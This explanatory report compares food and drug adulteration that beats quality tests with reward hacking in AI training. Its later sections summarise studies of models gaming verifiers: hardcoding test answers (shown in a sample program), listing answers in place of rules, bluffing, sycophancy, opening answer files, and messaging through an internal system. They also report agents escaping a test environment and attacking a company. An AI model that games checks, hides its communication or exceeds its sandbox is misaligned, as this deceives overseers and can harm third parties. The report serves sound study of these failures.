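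Investigators never found out who adulterated the heparin. Two Chinese dealers in raw heparin refused the FDA full access, according to GAO. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* compared raw and finished heparin and concluded that someone had added the contaminants deliberately at an early stage.

BioCentury's *Analytics behind the times* (2009) argues that the adulterator knew OSCS would pass the standard tests. This is probably right, because an inert filler would have been easier to obtain than OSCS, a chemically modified supplement. But the evidence is circumstantial, unlike the phone and computer records that European investigators obtained from honey traders.

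### Diethylene glycol

Glycerin is a sweet, syrupy liquid that manufacturers use in cough syrups and other liquid medicines. Diethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze and brake fluid, looks and tastes much like glycerin and costs less. The body turns it into an acid that damages the kidneys, and in many outbreaks more than 70 per cent of poisoned children die, according to *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*.

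In 1937 an American company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, and 107 people died, most of them children. The company had chosen the solvent itself, so this was not adulteration. The US Congress responded with a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. At least 15 major outbreaks of diethylene glycol poisoning have followed on six continents. *Diethylene glycol* lists outbreaks in Argentina, Bangladesh, India and Nigeria between 1990 and 1998.

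Basic identity tests for glycerin did not reliably distinguish it from diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Gas chromatography does, so medicine makers could have fixed this problem long ago. But a company that trusts the label on a drum, or runs only the basic test, can still end up with diethylene glycol in its medicinal syrup.

The Gambia had an outbreak of kidney failure among children between June and September 2022 (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023, *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*). On 5 October, WHO issued a warning about four syrups and named the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals as their manufacturer (Chopra, Attia and colleagues, 2023, *Cough syrups*). Laboratories in Ghana, France and Switzerland found high levels of diethylene glycol and the related ethylene glycol in medicine samples. Children who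 had taken the named syrups had higher odds of kidney injury than those who had not, according to *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children*. Contaminated syrups also killed children in Indonesia and Uzbekistan in 2022, and in India in 2025.

The evidence of intent is weaker for diethylene glycol than for heparin. *Protective factors* says that diethylene glycol sometimes replaces glycerin because of its cost, while *Diethylene glycol* says that its use in medicines is often accidental. Both can be true of the same bottle if a dishonest dealer sold diethylene glycol as glycerin to a careless manufacturer. The Gambian laboratory results show what was in the syrups, but not whether anyone put it there to save money.

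### Comparing the cases

The table compares the four tests that failed with the set of tests that replaced heparin's clotting test.

| Factor | Milk: total nitrogen | Honey: standard isotope test | Heparin: clotting test | Glycerin: basic identity tests | Heparin: tests since 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What else can pass | Many nitrogen compounds | Beet, rice and other C3 syrups | Other substances that slow clotting | Diethylene glycol | Nothing known |
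| Cost of the imitation | Less than half that of milk protein | About a fifth of the price of imported honey | About a hundredth of heparin | Below that of glycerin | Unknown, probably high |
| Published method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the seller test first? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with expensive equipment |
| Independent properties | One | One | One | Few | At least three |
| When harm appears | After months | Usually never | Within minutes, in some patients | Within days or weeks | Depends on the adulterant |

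The comparison makes tests look easier to beat than they are, because a test that nobody beats rarely makes the news. Five examples are also too few to clearly separate the effects of the factors, but they count against some simple explanations.

The milk test could be beaten partly because it was only loosely connected to the quality it was meant to measure. The heparin test measured the drug's main effect directly, but other substances could have the same effect. Doctors wanted a drug that slowed clotting without causing harm, and the test measured only whether it slowed clotting.

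Fraud seems to require a cheap imitation, since otherwise it doesn't pay. A shortage can make the fraud more attractive. Pig disease had reduced China's herds, and the price of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007. Pew reports an industry insider's estimate that one to three tons of OSCS earned its sellers $1 million to $3 million, or about $1,000 a kilogram, some 600 times the price of Zhang Yujun's protein powder. But later tests found OSCS in heparin from 2006, before the price rise, so the rise may explain how far the fraud spread but not how it began.

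All five methods are public, so publication can't explain why some are easier to beat than others. The newer heparin tests appear in the official American standard, yet no known adulterant passes them. Publishing a test helps a cheat only if he can find something cheap that passes it.

Being able to test a product before selling it makes that search easier. Suppose each recipe a seller tries has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If he tries ten and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

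1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 per cent

A recipe may pass a test because of measurement error and could then fail in the buyer's laboratory, but one that passes because the test can't detect the adulterant will keep passing. European honey traders used laboratory tests to adjust their blends. A milk dealer didn't need a laboratory, because he could see which deliveries the dairy accepted.

Visible harm can end a fraud, but it does not reliably reveal one. At least ten countries found OSCS in their heparin, but only the United States and Germany saw more reactions. A Brazilian hospital used heparin containing about 5 per cent OSCS without seeing any. Patients worldwide probably received millions of contaminated doses, but doctors reported only hundreds of reactions, according to *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections*. When a syrup contains diethylene glycol, parents and doctors often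 mistake the poisoning for the child's original illness and keep giving the syrup, and they realise only after the chemical dealer has been paid.

### Three tests with one weakness

The number of independent properties a seller has to match probably matters most. Suppose a buyer runs three tests, each of which misses 20 per cent of adulterated lots. If the misses are independent, the share that passes all three is

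0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent

or 8 lots in 1,000. Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 contain an additive that passes every test. Each test also misses 100 of the other 900, so it still misses 20 per cent overall. The number that passes all three is

100 + 900 × (1/9)³ = 101

The two extra tests have cut the misses from 200 to 101, rather than to 8. If every cheat then switches to the additive that passes all three tests, all 1,000 adulterated lots pass. The buyer still pays for three tests and rejects genuine lots that fail any one of them.

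All three methods in China's current protein standard measure nitrogen, so an adulterant that adds nitrogen can raise the results of all three. Repeating a measurement with a different instrument protects against a faulty instrument, but it doesn't protect against an adulterant that changes the property both instruments measure.

The newer heparin tests each measure a different property. NMR examines the structure of the sugar chains, chromatography separates them largely by charge, and a third test measures their molecular weight. A fourth measures how strongly the sample blocks two clotting enzymes, and the ratio of the two effects must be between 0.9 and 1.1. An imitation that passed all four tests would have to resemble heparin so closely that it might no longer be cheap to make.

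### Rewards and random checks

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strongly rewarding those tasks can draw effort away from the others. The employer may do better with a weaker reward, or even a fixed wage. Paying teachers by test scores is the usual example, since they may neglect whatever the test leaves out.

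The fake gluten in pet food earned a higher price when its protein reading was higher, which helps explain why sellers added melamine. A flat price for anything above a minimum would have removed the reward for adding more melamine once the product reached that minimum, but sellers could still have used melamine to reach it. A dairy that ignored protein altogether would remove the reason to add melamine, but farmers could then water their milk without disguising it.

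The theory of inspection games deals with how often to check. The cheating milk supplier in the first section's example breaks even at a 3 per cent chance of getting caught. With a perfect test, the dairy needs to check only one tanker in 33, chosen at random. If the test catches one cheat in ten, the dairy must check 30 per cent of tankers. If the test catches one in fifty, even checking every tanker isn't enough to deter the supplier.

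The dairy also needs a reason to keep checking. Suppose a check costs $50 and finding an adulterated tanker saves the dairy $1,000. Checking pays only if more than 5 per cent of tankers are adulterated. When cheating falls below that, the dairy checks less and cheating rises again, so in this simple game the rate of cheating settles at 5 per cent. A higher fine for cheating lets the dairy check less often but doesn't change that rate, while a $10 check would lower it to 1 per cent. The dairy could also commit to a fixed rate of checks, even when they seem to be finding nothing.

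Before the heparin crisis, the FDA inspected foreign drug plants about once every nine years, compared with every two to three years for American ones, according to Pew Health Group's *After Heparin* (2011). It inspected no Chinese heparin firms in the 20 months before the crisis. It had also approved Baxter's Chinese supplier without a visit, partly because it confused the plant with another one in its database. More visits might have exposed the plant's poor control of raw materials, but inspectors using the standard tests would still have missed the adulterant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS).

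### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to measure something closer to the quality itself. In 2009, USP replaced the clotting test with one that uses purified ingredients to measure heparin's effect on the two clotting enzymes, so OSCS does not interfere. Kishimoto and colleagues proposed testing for the harmful reaction itself, which could reveal other highly sulfated contaminants that cause it, even ones chemists had never seen.

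Better tests need better equipment and training. Only highly trained specialists can fully interpret heparin's NMR spectrum, so USP's experts simplified the task. The operator checks five groups of peaks and looks for signals in regions that should be empty. The experts validated this version on 31 samples. Szajek and colleagues believe that no other contaminant could get past the full set of tests. They know the tests well, but several worked for USP, the FDA or heparin manufacturers, and if a harmless imitation did get past, no patients would fall ill and reveal it. Citeline's *Heparin Adulteration Triggered Pharmaceutical Identity Crisis* mentions rumours that someone was already trying to devise a new adulterant.

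Rejecting a bad product is also difficult when buyers can't do without it. In February 2008 the FDA and Baxter postponed the wider recall for three weeks because the other main supplier could not yet cover the market. Meanwhile, the FDA told doctors who had only Baxter's heparin to use the lowest necessary dose and watch patients closely. Stricter testing works better when buyers have a second source ready, and Chinese dairies competing for scarce milk didn't have one either.

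Secret tests are harder for sellers to prepare for, but their results are also harder to enforce. American law treats a drug as adulterated if it fails USP's standards when tested by the specified methods. A manufacturer can repeat such a test and challenge the result, but not if he hasn't seen the method. Regulators could use secret tests to identify suspicious lots and published ones to prove the case. This fails when the published test can't detect the adulterant, as often happens with European honey.

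A better compromise is to publish all the methods but choose at random which ones to run on each lot. The laboratory can also keep part of every sample for the seller's own expert and for later testing. Baxter's supplier dated the contamination to 2006 by retesting heparin in 2008. Storing samples costs little and exposes sellers to tests that don't exist yet, but it deters them only if someone can still trace and punish them years later.

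Fingerprint tests suit heparin better than honey because genuine heparin varies less. In a study by 21 laboratories in eight countries, 122 samples had average molecular weights between 15,000 and 19,000. American heparin comes from one kind of animal tissue, whereas honey comes from many combinations of flowers. But manufacturing changes heparin's structure slightly, so very tight limits would reject some genuine batches.

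Some warning signs can be spotted without a laboratory. In the summer of 2007, the price of exported Chinese heparin more than doubled, which suggested a shortage, yet the volume of exports also jumped. Guy Villax, the head of a Portuguese drug-ingredient company, pointed this out in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Chinese Puzzle* (2008). The figures did not prove adulteration, because exporters might have been selling old stocks at the higher price, but they gave buyers a reason to ask where the extra heparin had come from. Villax was speaking after the fraud had come to light, and nobody has counted how often such changes turn out to be innocent.

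GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2011) describes a proposal for a clearinghouse where companies could anonymously share information about adulterated ingredients and sudden price changes. Companies were reluctant to report their suspicions because they could be sued over a false accusation. The FDA had discussed the idea but had no plans to carry it out. Two FDA offices, one for food and one for drugs, were already using price swings and weak test methods to identify products at risk, but neither had told the other.

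Records can also expose a product whose chemistry looks normal, such as honey with a false country of origin, although Schoder notes that sellers forge records too. The records must cover the right part of the supply chain. Since 2015, American law has required an electronic identifier on packages of prescription drugs. That helps to trace a finished vial, but raw heparin passes through small workshops and dealers who pool it long before it reaches a vial.

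## Do AI systems trained against a checkable score do the same?

A company that trains a language model to write software can't have a programmer read every program it writes, so it rewards programs that pass automatic tests, as a proxy for programs that work. In several experiments, models learned to pass checks like these without doing the task. But in one careful comparison, rewarding wrong programs did almost no measurable harm.

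### How a model learns from a check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers train a model on tasks that a program can mark. This program, called the verifier, might run software tests or compare a number with the known answer. At each training step, the model writes several answers to the same task and the verifier marks them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that accepted answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely.

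GRPO, the algorithm in two of the experiments below, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same task. Suppose the model writes eight programs, and the three that pass the tests earn 1 point each while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.375, so each passing program counts as +0.625 and each failing one as −0.375. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. A wrong program that happens to pass counts the same as a correct one, because the algorithm uses only the score.

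Reward hacking means getting a high score from a verifier without doing what the score was meant to measure. It doesn't require intent to deceive. If one of the model's answers passes without solving the task, training tends to make similar answers more common.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a "proxy gap" between the intended quality r* and the score r̃:

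Δ = r* − r̃

The watered milk in the first section's example tested at 30 units of protein but contained 20, so its gap was −10. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter definition, by Skalse and colleagues, which counts something as reward hacking only if optimizing for the score lowers the real quality. A model can collect undeserved reward while improving at the task, so the two definitions sometimes classify the same case differently.

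### A program that only passes its tests

Take the task of finding the nth term of a sequence that starts at a and rises by d each time. The correct program returns a + (n − 1) × d. Suppose the verifier runs three tests: a = 1, n = 5, d = 2 should give 9; a = 2, n = 6, d = 4 should give 22; and a = 1, n = 4, d = 5 should give 16. A model that can see the tests could write this:

```
def term(a, n, d):
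    if (a, n, d) == (1, 5, 2): return 9
    if (a, n, d) == (2, 6, 4): return 22
    return 16
```

The program passes every test and earns the full reward, but it returns 16 for almost any other input.

A less obviously wrong program ignores the minus sign when d is negative. It also passes, because none of the three tests uses a falling sequence. For the third term of 10, 8, 6, it returns 14. It looks like an honest attempt with a bug, which a programmer might miss at a glance. One more test, with a negative d, would catch both programs.

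*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes verifiers that accept a program's printed output as evidence that it works, so a program could earn the reward by printing the right words. Models have also interfered with tests by overwriting them, deleting the checks inside them or making the program stop before the tests finish.

### Listing the trains

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explained the direction, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train in the example, so a model could pass by listing the directions (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on) instead of giving a rule.

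To find these shortcuts, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of train names doesn't. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed with the original names and failed with the new ones.

Each model attempted 1,000 tasks. These are some of the results:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest 250 tasks solved with a real rule |
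|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B, trained for longer | 13 | 2% |

Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the tasks and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5 nano took most of them, but GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts on the harder tasks. When GPT-5 mini was allowed to reason for longer, it took more shortcuts and also found many more real solutions.

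Eight models that had not been trained with verifiable rewards took no shortcuts, but neither did two Olmo-3 models that had been. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Their conclusion that the behaviour is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards is therefore too strong.

Some shortcuts looked like rules. GPT-5 wrote one that classified a train as eastbound if it contained a certain named car, or another named car, and so on through the list. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal what they are doing. A simpler explanation is that the task required a rule, so the model put its list into that form.

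Their training experiment is better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in the same way, except for using the ordinary check for one and the renamed check for the other. For about 250 steps, the first copy did equally well on both checks. Then its score on the ordinary check kept rising while its score on the renamed one levelled off, and by step 500 the two scores were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The second copy never developed a gap. The researchers trained each copy only once, so the size or timing of the gap might differ in another run.

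### When bluffing pays

Renaming the trains fully fixes that check, but some answers can't be checked in full. A program can pass any number of tests and still be wrong, because it may fail on an input the tests didn't include.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, built an experiment around this asymmetry. A model reads a short program and says whether it is correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it receives a reward of r if the program does fail on that input. If it answers "correct", it receives a reward of b without any check, even if the program is buggy.

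Let p be the share of the model's attempted counterexamples that work. An honest attempt then earns p × r on average, and training should favour it over the bluff when

p × r > b

One of the coding models started with p = 0.735. If a bluff scores 1 point, a working counterexample has to score more than 1 ÷ 0.735 = 1.36 points. The cheating milk supplier faced a similar comparison between the cost of powder and the cost of protein.

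Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions, including logic puzzles, two coding models, and school mathematics in which the unchecked answer was "I don't know". They called a run collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict on at most 20 per cent of the relevant problems. No run above the rule's threshold collapsed.

Slightly below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the check rewarded improvement. In one puzzle condition, p × r was 95 per cent of b. Four runs with the real check first moved towards bluffing, then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent honesty because the model got better at the honest answer before bluffs replaced it. Four comparison runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Honesty collapsed in all four because getting better did not increase the model's reward.

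Their full condition has one more term:

p̃ × r ÷ b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards problems on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull towards saying "correct" that comes from programs that really are correct. This pull is strong early in training and then fades, which explains why runs just above the simple threshold first became less honest and then recovered.

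Increasing the reward for counterexamples helps only up to a point. When p × r was three times b, both coding models labeled about half of the correct programs as buggy.

The researchers could still read the true answer from the internal activity of one of the collapsed puzzle models, using a simple statistical tool they had fitted before training. So the training seems to have changed the answer the model gave more than the answer it computed.

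The experiment made bluffing easier than usual because it rewarded the answer "correct" on every buggy program. Real tests catch many bugs, which lowers the average reward for a bluff. The models were also small, with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

### When a weak check did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports the strongest result in the other direction. Zhang compared two sets of tests for the same 250 short programming tasks. The original set has about three tests per task and accepts some wrong programs, while the other has about 105 automatically generated tests per task. He trained one group of models on each set, with five runs per group and 400 steps per run, and committed to the main analysis before he had any results.

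He then gave both groups 292 new tasks and marked their answers with the larger kind of test set. The models trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower. Allowing for chance, the true difference was probably no more than 0.75 points. Zhang had set 1.5 points in advance as the limit for calling the weak tests harmless. Both groups had improved by about 2 points over the untrained model, so the gap wasn't small just because neither group had learned anything.

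The weak tests rewarded faulty programs. Models trained on them scored 8.37 points higher during training than models trained on the larger set, but performed no better afterwards. On tasks that Zhang had identified before training as weakly tested, 45.9 per cent of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1 per cent on the other tasks.

Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set of tests and found that faulty tests had rejected some acceptable programs. His estimate of the share that were really wrong fell from 69 to 48 per cent as he refined the audit rules. The figures for two other small models were 45 and 63 per cent.

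The share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones hardly changed during training, from 14.5 per cent in the first quarter to 15.2 per cent in the last. Untrained models made most of the same mistakes when Zhang sampled them on the worst-affected tasks, and he found no sign of programs written to fool the tests. Training with weak tests seems to have left existing bugs in place rather than taught the models new ways to fool the tests.

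The GRPO arithmetic helps explain this. A correct program and a buggy one that both pass get the same reward, so training doesn't push the model from one towards the other. Training favours wrong programs outright only when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with at least one pass.

Helff and colleagues' model may have learned to cheat when Zhang's didn't because it was larger, with 7 billion parameters compared with 1 to 1.5 billion, or because its tasks were different. The most plausible reason, though neither experiment tested it, is that listing the trains works on every task in its set, so training can reward that one trick thousands of times. A missing minus sign that helps on one programming task is useless on the next.

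Two other studies that Zhang cites fit this explanation. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that training still works when a verifier makes random errors on up to 15 per cent of answers, because the errors average out. Egashira and colleagues (2026) put systematic errors into arithmetic tasks instead, and the results ranged from slower learning to complete collapse, depending on the error pattern.

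Zhang's result is a good reason not to assume that every leaky test ruins a model. It is weak evidence about large models, which train for longer on harder tasks, though he did extend the training to 800 steps and again saw no growth in the share of wrong programs. One of his three models did 1.6 points worse on new tasks of the weakly tested kind, which hints at local damage, but the other two did not clearly show the same drop.

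### Approval as the score

Many qualities of an answer, such as whether it is helpful, have no automatic test. Developers instead show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A scoring model, usually called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the language model then trains against its predictions. Wang and colleagues give the usual target, which in words is

predicted approval − β × drift

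Drift measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this training, and β sets how heavily to penalise it. Drift is penalised because the scoring model was trained on ordinary answers and may be badly wrong about strange ones.

Reviewers often prefer answers that are longer, more authoritative in tone or neatly formatted, and these features are easier to produce than better reasoning. Wang and colleagues list excessive length and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) as typical results. Some developers replace the human reviewers with an AI judge, which costs less, but the model being trained can then learn to score well by exploiting the judge's own biases.

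Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large scoring model, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement and trained smaller scoring models on its choices. As they optimised answers against a small model, its score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The early gains were real, so a developer who looked only at the small model's score couldn't tell when to stop.

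More recent work has found the same kind of inflation with AI judges. In a study by Zhou (2026), which Zhang cites, a model was trained against a judge without access to correct answers, and the model's scores rose more than its answers improved. Zhou got the same inflation without training, by generating many answers and keeping the one the judge scored highest, so selecting answers by a flawed score is enough to cause it. Zhang also cites Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who found that models increasingly exploited written marking criteria as training went on.

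### What else a model learns from cheating

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examines whether learning to fool a set of tests affects a model in ways beyond making it write bad code. The researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where those cheats worked, taken from the company's real training process.

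The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. In other tests it also cooperated with malicious requests, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage work on software. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

These wider effects disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, although it still cheated. So the harm seems to depend on whether the model treats its behaviour as cheating, and not only on which programs are rewarded. Zhang makes a related point about his own experiment, where the rewarded programs looked like honest mistakes, and his result is compatible with Anthropic's.

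The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so their experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that further Anthropic research, published in August 2026, also found cheating spreading into more serious misbehaviour.

### Catching finished models in the act

Researchers have usually measured how often a finished model cheats by reading records of its work or asking another AI model to read them. Reading them by hand is slow, and an AI judge can be wrong. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat so that a simple program could detect when a model took one.

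The experiments used text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word. The model could also browse some files, including one that contained the answer and another that revealed a bug in the game's code. The program recorded a hack whenever the model opened the answer file or exploited the bug. Opening the file counted even if the model didn't use the answer, so the rates may include some harmless cases.

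The researchers tested five models on three games at five levels of difficulty. In most cases, cheating rose steadily as the games got harder, as it had with the trains. Forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it. They ran each combination only 10 times, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single figure.

Three of the models also played ten games of Wordle in a row, with access to the earlier games. A model often played several games before it first cheated, but after that it nearly always cheated again.

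In a broader comparison of 12 models on 21 games, average cheating rates ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates also differed widely between kinds of cheating. GPT-5.4 never opened an answer file but exploited a bug in 28 per cent of its runs. GLM-5.1 opened the answer file in 10 per cent of runs and read its opponent's secret instructions in 60 per cent. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) has since applied the method to realistic programming tasks.

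### Cheating rates in December 2026

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026. It reports how often 20 AI models, working as agents that use tools to carry out tasks, cheated in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. The table combines its figures with others from Faisal and from 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch.

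| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which comes close to the best model's figure at the low end and Gemini 4 Neon's at the high end. Chance can't explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent.

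Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. These rates don't support a simple version of that claim, since some of the most capable models cheat least. GPT-5 also took far fewer shortcuts on the train puzzles than the much weaker GPT-5 nano. A capable model can often do the task properly, so it has less need to cheat, and developers may also have trained the newest models not to cheat. The argument could still hold for tasks at the limit of a model's ability.

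A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 leading models on 23 computer security challenges in July. They passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of skill. Models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system's files. Increasingly severe warnings not to cheat reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more after a warning.

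According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during another security test that month, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Faisal also reports that agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

All these rates depend on what the researchers count as cheating. Gray Swan includes an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using. That agent did harm, but it may have been careless rather than dishonest. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment that asked OpenAI's Astra model to show its own ability at chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never mentioned it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games.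 Its failure to mention the program in the first 20 games still looks bad, but the original instructions were ambiguous.

Counts can also be too low. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to look for actions that break a test's rules. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

Most of these tests also examine one agent at a time, while companies increasingly use agents in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When he told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, and 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat.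 Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on new problems, even with no teammate's work to copy.

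## How far does the comparison with food fraud hold for AI?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI training with melamine in milk or syrup in honey, so there is no published criticism of this report's comparison. The closest published comparisons involve cars, companies and criminals.

In *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), Schneier described how Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect an emissions test and behave differently during it. He argued that an AI asked to maximise an engine's performance while passing the test might find the same trick without understanding that it was cheating. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* also mentions Volkswagen when it describes models that behave safely only when a prompt reads like an auditor's. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares reward hacking with corporations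 that act immorally but legally. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses theories of crime to generate hypotheses about AI models, "not as claims that machines are offenders".

Melamine milk is a closer match than Volkswagen's cars for a program that passes its tests and then fails its users. The cars had to detect a test and change how they ran in order to pass, while the milk was the same inside and outside the laboratory.

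### What matches

In both fields, the score is only loosely related to quality. Wang and colleagues describe scoring as a kind of compression that reduces many qualities to one number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may then get the same score, just as honey and beet syrup can give the same isotope reading.

Cheating also has to have an advantage over doing the work. For a milk dealer, it had to cost less per unit of measured protein. In AI training, bad answers have to come up more often than good ones or receive a higher reward on average.

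The trick also has to work repeatedly, as melamine does in any milk and listing the trains does in any of the train puzzles.

Fixing a rule often leads to a new exploit. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, removed the fixes from 32 real regulations whose loopholes authorities had closed. They trained a model to score well under the original rules without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever it exploited one, they added a rule against it and continued training. The trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes, compared with 43 per cent for the same model given the growing list of rules but no training. As the rules accumulated, the trained model moved on to subtler loopholes.

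The experiment was designed to encourage this. A strategy that broke a new rule earned nothing, and one that beat the previous best earned a bonus. Another language model simulated the results, so some of the loopholes might not work in reality.

Some real incidents look similar. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked some commands for reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried other commands. OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to each other. The company noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Honey sellers switched from maize syrup to rice and beet syrup in much the same way, though far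 more slowly.

### Cheating without a cheat

Somebody had to work out that melamine would pass a protein test, but an AI model can learn to cheat in training without anyone planning it. In IBM's experiments, models found some exploits by chance, received a reward and then used them more often. Rogero cites a simpler medical case, in which a model trained to find pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients. The AI problem is harder because cheating can appear even when everyone involved is honest.

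However, Schneier's contrast between a human cheat and an unwitting machine has weakened since 2021. Many models now write out their reasoning, and some of this reasoning is about how to fool the grader. In one set of tests that Rogero cites, 72 per cent of the cheating episodes included a written rationale. European investigators had to search traders' phones and computers for evidence like this, while a developer can collect it from every run. This makes cheating easier to investigate in AI than in food, as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

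### Many more attempts

A syrup maker might test ten blends before finding one that passes, whereas a model may generate hundreds of thousands of answers during training, and the verifier scores every one.

Suppose an exploit turns up by chance in one answer out of 10,000. Ten attempts have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. With 100,000 attempts, the chance is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 99.995 per cent

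Training also reinforces rare successes especially strongly. Under GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, a passing answer counts as +0.375 if five out of eight answers pass, but as +0.875 if it is the only one that passes. When a task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, the only passing answer may well be one that cheats.

This difference makes the problem much harder in AI, where a check that would last for years in the food trade could stop working within a single training run. The developer's one advantage is being able to keep a record of every attempt, whereas a food regulator never sees the blends that failed.

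### One company controls the product and the test

The biggest advantage AI developers have over food regulators is that they can replace a faulty test in a day, regrade old answers and retrain the model from an earlier version. A food regulator may need years to change an official test and can't redesign the adulterator's factory.

But it helps only if the developer knows that something is wrong and wants to fix it. A rising score looks like progress. Schneier predicted that when an AI found Volkswagen's trick, the programmers would be satisfied and "the accountants ecstatic". Chinese dairies that were short of milk had a similar reason not to look closely at the milk they bought.

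A model may also keep cheating after the test is replaced. IBM Research reports that models which had learned one exploit could apply it to new tasks and found other exploits more quickly. Models trained on a cheating model's answers also cheated more. Customers and governments don't control the training, so they are in much the same position as a food regulator.

### Penalties without fear

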